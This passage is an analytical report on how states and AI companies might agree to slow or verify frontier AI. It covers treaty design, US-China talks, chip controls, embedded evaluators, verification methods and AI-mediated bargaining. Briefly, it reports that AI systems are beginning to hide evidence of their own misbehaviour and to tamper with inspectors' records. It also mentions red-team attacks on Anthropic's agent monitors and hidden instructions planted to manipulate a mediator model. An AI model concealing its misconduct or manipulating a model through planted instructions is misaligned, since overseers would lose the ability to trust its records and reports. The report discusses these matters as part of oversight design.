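At a 10% risk, detection alone cannot protect the agreement, because an open race is worth 45 to a state that cheats, slightly more than the agreement is. If the cheat's chips are disabled, the same agreement holds as long as the states catch cheats a little over half the time. The hardware helps more by disabling chips after cheating than by detecting it.

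This assumes that no state can remove the component or build ordinary chips in secret. Companies have already sold millions of AI chips without the component, and a state could use those. The states would also have to agree on who may change the rules. A government that could switch off its rival's chips would gain much of the advantage the agreement was meant to deny both, so the rival would have good reason not to install them.

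### A draft treaty

Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that regards superintelligence as likely to kill everyone, have written a treaty that would stop work towards it. Their *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) envisages a coalition led by the United States and China. It has three main parts:

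- **Training.** Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, roughly a twentieth of what outside analysts think OpenAI used for GPT-4. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ is legal but monitored.
- **Chips.** States register and monitor every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, an Nvidia model from 2022.
- **Research.** Members ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify.

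People could keep using existing AI systems. The limit on chips is low because someone could use a large hidden cluster to exceed the limit on training. Sixteen H100s running at typical efficiency would need about five years to carry out 10²⁴ calculations, which gives inspectors time to find them. Research is banned for a similar reason, since a method that needed a hundredth of the computing would let the same 16 chips do in three weeks what now takes five years.

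The research ban would be the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, since a few people can do research on paper, and it would restrict scientists far more than most arms treaties do. Scher and colleagues believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if it took effect today, but they admit that progress in AI could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist. The treaty sets the same limits for both leading powers, so a government that expected to win the AI race would be giving up more than its rival and might want something in return.

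States can reach agreements on AI that fall well short of binding limits, even if binding limits are unlikely for now. Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, considers binding coordination on AI close to impossible at present. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thinks an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

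### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The US and Chinese governments held their first exchange on AI during trade talks in September 2026, as Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports. Later that week, Xi Jinping visited Donald Trump in Washington, and they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House expected the dialogue to meet by November.

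The United States and China did not fully agree on what to call AI. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and wrote that Xi seemed to like the term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

An incident channel could prevent a dangerous mistake, though it would not limit anyone's AI. If American AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, points out that neither government has a clear way to reassure the other in such a case. Neither wants a war over an accident, so the channel would be useful whichever game the states are playing. Agreeing to set it up therefore reveals little about whether they would accept limits on AI.

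A state's claim that an incident was an accident would also have to be believable, since a state that had launched a deliberate attack would say the same. The channel would work better if the states had agreed in advance on what evidence to share, but as of September they had not publicly defined an incident or named the officials who would answer. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, called for the November round to decide which events to report, how quickly, and what should happen to a government that fails to report them. It also called for common definitions of a major risk and a serious loss of control. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke more modestly of exchanging good practices for testing models before their release.

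Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump said they both thought some safeguards, at least minimal ones, would be good. iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reports that when a reporter asked what that meant, Trump answered that they had not discussed definitions.

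The most specific result concerned weapons. Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions this. The promise is also easy to keep, because a general who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is involved. Neither side could tell from outside whether the other had involved a person at all.

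An unwritten understanding depends heavily on the people who reached it, and their successors may not keep it. Trump told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump also told the summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, which seems to rule out anything like the draft treaty while he is president.

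### Chips as a weapon and as a payment

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips, which Chinese companies had been renting in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the new rule requires a licence to ship the chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the US. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. China's foreign ministry had already denounced American chip controls as "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*.

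Direct sales were also shrinking. Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping its licensed H200 chips to China. Bessent said that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence, but that Chinese companies were ordering few of them while they tried to develop their own.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe slowing down competitors as one of a racing state's two priorities, and the controls fit that description. Bessent defended the American lead as the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using. In his account, competition and the military understanding do not affect each other.

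The controls make an agreement a little harder to reach, but also less necessary if the leader uses its advantage to be careful. In the model of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, increasing the leader's chance of winning from 90% to 99% raises the minimum *C* at which the weaker state will pause from 3.7 to 4.1. But it also makes the weaker state less likely to win if it races against a leader taking every precaution, which reduces the chance that the weaker state causes a catastrophe from 5% to below 1%. The danger remains if the leader keeps racing.

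The United States could instead offer China chips in a deal like the one Stafford and Trager propose. Trump has suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced, but he did not present this as a reward for restraint in AI. China would probably value such an offer less as its own chips improve, so the United States may gain more by making it soon.

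Chan thinks Trump is willing to talk because he believes the United States is ahead. That confidence may not make him willing to accept limits, since a government that is sure it will win has little reason to share the gains. In the subversion case, though, the leader is also the one that can most safely pause.

The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, and officials were preparing it through the same channels as the trade talks. It is unclear whether it took place. Tying AI to trade gives China and the United States more to bargain with, but exposes the dialogue to tariff disputes. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

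Trump and Xi should have another chance to meet at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami on 14 and 15 December. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that Washington had cut back the summit's agenda. Washington has not invited the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, who normally attend, according to myportal.gr's *ΗΠΑ*. Any progress on AI in Miami is more likely to come from a private conversation between the two leaders than from the other governments there.

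## Intermediaries proposed and existing for AI agreements

Several organisations already do part of an intermediary's work for AI. They test models, share information or host talks, but few have any power over a frontier developer.

| Organisation | Main work | Power over developers | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and UK AI institutes | Test models | None without the developer's consent | Taxpayers |
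| International network of institutes | Compares testing methods | None | Member governments |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Summarise research and host talks | None | The UN and donors |
| Frontier Model Forum | Shares safety information among companies | None | Member companies |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Inspect and report | Publicity | Donors, in the case of METR |

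### Government institutes, the UN and the industry's forum

In November 2023 the British and American governments each announced an AI safety institute, now called the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, respectively. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give the American institute access to major new models before and after their release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. The British institute tested one of Anthropic's models that year and shared the results with the Americans.

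Tests by government institutes have found real problems. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that CAISI, the American institute, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites on a user's behalf. An attack that exploited them worked about half the time and could have let a hacker impersonate the user. OpenAI had good reason to welcome this discovery because the flaws endangered its own customers, but it would have less reason to welcome a finding that delayed a profitable launch.

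The institutes depend on developers' goodwill. Chatham House points out that most regulators cannot force developers to disclose their data or test results and lack the computing power to check for themselves. Britain gave its institute £100 million for its first two years, which Chatham House says is less than a major developer spends in a week. The European Union is an exception, because its AI Office can demand information from developers and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide revenue.

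Nine countries and the EU formed a network of AI safety institutes in 2024. China is not a member, so the network cannot carry information between the US and Chinese governments, the two whose agreement matters most.

In 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a yearly Global Dialogue among governments and a scientific panel of 40 experts, who summarise research on AI without recommending policies. The panel could help states agree on how dangerous AI is, but the United States voted against appointing its members. Chatham House doubts that the UN has the speed or technical capacity to keep up with AI, and warns that the UN's search for consensus tends to produce whatever the least willing government will accept.

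The Frontier Model Forum is the nearest equivalent among companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined a year later. Its members agreed in 2025 to share information about security flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. Like the nuclear operators' institute, the Forum is funded by its members, but it does not inspect them, and no insurer charges them more for ignoring it.

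### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's promise to let outsiders work inside Anthropic took effect on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, access much like an employee's. Altman had promised the same at OpenAI, which signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November.

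The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. Its sources are NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
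| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and records, and staff whom OpenAI chooses |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legal advice and the design of its models | Anything it considers technically infeasible, insecure or a trade secret to share |
| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

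Both evaluators can object publicly if redactions weaken their reports. But Apollo can publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Zvi is glad that OpenAI has given the evaluators access but argues that it has not kept Altman's promise. That seems right, since OpenAI itself called METR's assessment less extensive than the one METR had proposed in October, according to Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI. The four groups have different jobs. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it closer to a consultant than an inspector.

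Anthropic's other evaluators also have less freedom than METR. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's account of chemical and biological risks, needs the company's approval to publish.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank examiner works for a government that can punish the bank, while the AI companies choose their own evaluators. NDTV reports that both companies first sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish.

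METR does not depend on the companies for money. METR's *Featured Research* states that it takes no payment for this work, although developers give it free use of their models. Its donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, roughly half of what Britain gave its institute for two years. But METR does depend on the companies for access, and an evaluator that wants access again may be reluctant to offend them.

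Small teams can still discover a lot. In the spring, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found new weaknesses. In October, METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI that also found some. A review can also change what a company tells the public. After examining Anthropic's claims about the risks of automated research, METR (2026) published a second version of its review, in which it anticipated changes to Anthropic's report.

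Investigating an accident is harder. The three researchers who examined the attack on Hugging Face had six days at OpenAI's offices. They had so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which the researchers said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

METR has also come close to mediating among rivals. Early in 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and see confidential evidence. METR gave each company a private report and then published a joint one. The companies could decide which secrets it disclosed but could not edit its conclusions. An evaluator in this position could tell each company whether the others were keeping a safety agreement, without revealing who was ahead. It would also be an attractive target for spies. METR disclosed two security incidents in August, including the theft of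 a key to some public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

### Certifying whole countries

An agreement between states would need inspectors not chosen by any company. In May 2023 Altman and two other OpenAI leaders proposed an agency like the IAEA that could inspect the most powerful AI projects, demand audits and restrict the use of their systems. But Chatham House argues that China cannot accept inspections that expose confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or training methods, and that the United States sees no reason to bind its own industry by treaty.

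Robert Trager and colleagues offered a less intrusive design later that year in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). Their proposed organisation would certify countries instead of companies:

1. Member states agree on minimum safety standards.
2. Each government writes the standards into law and enforces them on its own companies.
3. The international organisation audits how well each government does this, much as the UN's aviation agency audits national oversight of airlines.
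4. Members ban imports that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and may also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

The international auditors would not need to see a company's models, which might make the plan easier for China to accept. But they would have to trust a government's account of companies it may want to protect. The plan also covers only civilian AI, so a state could move a dangerous project into its military.

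The trade penalty would work best against small countries that buy their chips and software abroad, and would be much weaker against the United States and China. If the organisation refused to certify the United States, the other members would have to stop buying American AI products and hope that the US government gave in before their own businesses did.

### What inspectors can check

An agreement can forbid only what inspectors might detect. The largest projects are hard to hide because a data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips uses about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city, and appears on satellite images. But sixteen of these chips, the limit in the draft treaty, use about 22 kilowatts and would fit in a basement.

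| What an inspector wants to know | Can the inspector find out today? |
|---|---|
| Whether a country has a very large data centre | Usually, from satellite images and electricity use |
| How many chips a declared site contains | Yes, if the owner lets inspectors count them |
| How a model behaves | Partly, if the developer hands over the right model |
| What the chips are computing | Only with a good deal of help from the owner |
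| Whether someone is secretly using a few dozen chips | Rarely |
| Whether researchers have found a cheaper way to train a model | Rarely, unless one of them talks |

Better hardware could help with the fourth question. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors could then compare the fingerprints on a random sample of chips with the training the owner had declared. If 1% of a country's registered chips had taken part in a secret run, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time, whether the country had a hundred thousand chips or ten million. If only 0.1% had, inspectors would need to check about 3,000. Sampling would miss any chips the country had not registered.

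*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) identifies six largely independent ways in which states could eventually check compliance with rules on large-scale AI, using features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and information from people such as whistleblowers. Several methods are better than one because a violator would have to evade them all. If each of three independent methods had a 50% chance of catching a violation, it would go undetected only one time in eight. But engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the devices.

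Unlike nuclear material, AI systems can also tamper with the records inspectors rely on. METR warned in October that they are starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour. A company could therefore give inspectors everything it had and still mislead them.

### A matchmaker that charges for speed

Kapelko proposes an intermediary that would offer companies a profit instead of an inspection. It would work as follows:

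1. The matchmaker finds two companies with complementary resources, such as spare computing power and useful data. It helps them agree on terms without exposing their secrets, and checks that both comply.
2. The deal makes both companies more valuable, and they share the gain.
3. They pay a fee equal to the expected harm from reaching deployment sooner.
4. The matchmaker spends the fee on safety research.
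5. As safety improves, the companies leave Tan's "suicide region", where they race although they expect to lose by it.

The plan has three conditions. Companies must gain more by using the matchmaker than by dealing with each other directly or not at all. The fee must reflect how much the deal speeds up the race. And the money must make AI safer without making it more capable.

The first condition is doubtful. Suppose two companies are worth $1 trillion each, and a deal would raise each company's value by 10%, a combined gain of $200 billion. They would need a matchmaker only if arranging the deal themselves cost more than that, and lawyers and engineers are unlikely to cost so much. Anthropic already rents computing power from its rival Google. If companies turn down such profitable deals, they are probably afraid of helping a competitor, and a matchmaker would not remove that fear.

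The second condition conflicts with the first. Suppose the companies' value normally grows by 20% a year. By Kapelko's formula, the deal brings deployment forward by about a year. If losing a year of safety research adds five percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, and the catastrophe would cost $16 trillion, as much as Covid cost the United States, the fee should be 5% of that, or $800 billion. The companies would not pay $800 billion to gain $200 billion. Smaller deals would not help, because the gain and the fee shrink in proportion. In this example, companies would join only if a catastrophe cost less than $4 trillion.

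Kapelko avoids this conflict by assuming that the gains from cooperation exceed any reasonable fee. If the matchmaker charged less, say $100 billion, each company would gain $50 billion. The deal would still speed up the race, so the $100 billion would have to fund enough research to reduce the chance of catastrophe by more than five percentage points. That is possible, since the sum is enormous by the standards of safety research. But collecting the "correct" fee would not by itself make the deal safe, because a catastrophe can't be undone with the money collected.

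Under this formula, the fee is close to zero when safety research is achieving almost nothing, because losing a year of it would do little harm. The matchmaker would therefore raise the least money when safety research most needed it.

Kapelko treats the third condition as the most serious. Research on how models work, for example, can help engineers make them both safer and more powerful. If too much of the money funds research that also makes models more powerful, arranging more deals will not make the plan work. In the stricter version of the model, quadrupling the number of deals would at best halve the time needed to make AI safe enough, but could cut the time until dangerous deployment by almost three-quarters. Kapelko suggests funding only projects whose results have little correlation with the general ability of AI models, though he accepts that some overlap is probably unavoidable.

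Companies might also use the matchmaker once and then deal directly to avoid the fee. Kapelko would exclude them from future deals. With a fee of $100 billion, a company would save $50 billion by bypassing the matchmaker once. If it could otherwise expect one new deal a year worth $50 billion, exclusion would cost it about $1 trillion at a 5% discount rate. But four companies form only six pairs, so new deals could soon run out, and two excluded companies could keep dealing with each other.

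The matchmaker could not pair American companies with Chinese ones without breaking export controls. Kapelko sees it as a network within one bloc, where its deals could help that bloc pull ahead of the other.

### AI agents that bargain for everyone

People outside the companies still have no part in the negotiations. In an essay for Cosmos Institute, Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, suggests a way to include them. He imagines each person having an AI agent that represents their preferences and can negotiate instantly with millions of other agents.

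In one of his examples, a delivery company's agent plans a route past the home of a child with asthma. The family's agent asks a high price for allowing diesel fumes, so the company either pays or sends the truck down another street. In another, the agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition within moments and name a price for accepting a factory's pollution. Computers would hold deposits and pay them out automatically, so people would rarely need to go to court.

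This could make it much easier to find people and negotiate with them, but it would not make them honest about what they want. Krier describes a developer who needs the consent of every homeowner on a street. Each owner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software combines the answers into one offer. He argues that owners would not benefit from exaggerating, because everyone receives the same price.

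An owner can sometimes gain by overstating the price they would accept. Suppose a developer needs the consent of three owners, who would accept 10, 20 and 30. The lowest common price that satisfies all of them is 30 each, or 90 in total. If the third owner claims to need 40, the total rises to 120. A developer willing to pay 150 will still agree, and the third owner gains 10 by lying. Krier would discourage this by taxing people on the prices they claim and making those who block a project pay for the benefits that others lose. Both remedies would probably work, but they require an authority that can force people to pay.

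The impossibility results for large groups also apply to AI agents, because negotiating faster does not reveal what each party privately values.

Krier excludes catastrophic risks from his proposal, so it is not a plan for preventing an AI catastrophe. He writes that a terrorist who wants to release a pathogen is not someone to bargain with, and that the state must forbid actions that threaten civilisation. The state must also enforce the agents' contracts.

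### A language model as a sealed mediator

Another proposal uses AI to help a few powerful rivals instead of millions of individuals. The mediator would be a language model running inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer chip that even the computer's owner cannot look into. A negotiation would have four steps:

1. The parties inspect the program and the model's instructions, and the chip proves that it is running exactly what they approved.
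2. Each party sends its real position in encrypted form. A company might offer to pause training above a certain size if its rivals do, with an exception for safety research.
3. The model looks for terms that all of them could accept.
4. It announces either those terms or that no deal is possible, and the system deletes everything else.

The rivals would learn little from a failed negotiation, so they would risk less by trying. A sealed program might also solve the problem Moravcsik raised, that governments hide information from mediators as well as from each other. And it might be better than a human diplomat at letting talks fail, as the mediator in Hörner and colleagues' model must, because it could follow an instruction to stop. But the instruction would be ineffective if the parties expected to restart the program.

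Even with secrecy, a company could exaggerate the payment it needs or use the system to spy on its rival. If the rival's lowest price were between 0 and 100, seven rounds of "deal" or "no deal" would be enough to locate it to within 1. The parties would need to limit the number of attempts or make every accepted offer binding.

The technology raises further doubts. Security researchers have extracted secrets from sealed parts of chips before, including Intel's in 2018, and the intelligence services of the United States and China would have far more resources than those researchers. Each government might also suspect a chip or model made in the other's country. A party could hide instructions in its submission to manipulate the model. The idea is still a rough outline, and people should test it on small commercial disputes before anyone relies on it for AI safety.

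### When talking is free but cheating pays

Both proposals assume that parties fail to agree largely because negotiating is difficult or risky. *The AI Layoff Trap* gives a reason to think this is often wrong. It concerns companies that replace workers with AI, which leaves those workers with less to spend on the companies' products.

Suppose ten companies sell to the same customers. Automating one job saves a company 30 but costs the industry 50 in lost sales. The company bears only 5 of that loss, so it gains 25, while the other nine lose 45 between them. Every company therefore automates, whatever the others do. They could discuss this for free and agree that they would all be better off stopping, but each would still gain by breaking the agreement.

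The paper also considers AI agents that bargain on behalf of workers. Suppose they win severance pay of 20 per job, and workers spend half of it on the industry's products. The company then saves only 10, and the lost sales fall to 40, of which it bears 4. It still gains 6 by automating, while its rivals lose 36. The workers' agents cannot fix this, because much of the harm falls on the owners of other companies. The paper proposes a tax on automation as the remedy.

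The same reasoning applies to safety only when racing is a developer's best option whatever its rivals do. If developers fear a catastrophe enough to hold back when their rivals also do, they mainly need assurance that the others will hold back, which easier communication could help provide.

The paper gives other reasons why a deal among companies would fail, and some apply to AI safety better than others. One is that the industry has many companies, which is less of a problem for safety because AI has few frontier developers. Another is that rivals cannot observe how much a company automates. They cannot easily observe its safety work either, though embedded evaluators might. The paper also points out that automation is hard to reverse, so later punishment cannot undo it. This objection is even stronger for AI safety, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once people around the world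 have copied it.

Loyal AI agents might worsen free riding among the general public. If eight billion people each paid $10, they could offer developers $80 billion to slow down. But an agent that served only its owner's interests would advise keeping the $10, because one payment makes no difference. People sometimes contribute out of decency or habit, and such an agent could talk them out of it. The public would do better if the law required developers to get its permission to proceed, because developers would then have to make the public an offer.

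The strongest part of Krier's proposal is therefore that it would make agreements easier to enforce, rather than easier to negotiate. *The AI Layoff Trap* rules out agreements that companies are free to break, but a large enough deposit makes breaking one unprofitable. Software could hold the deposits and pay them out without a judge. Someone would still have to report whether a company had cheated, and inspectors cannot yet reliably find out what a company's chips are computing.
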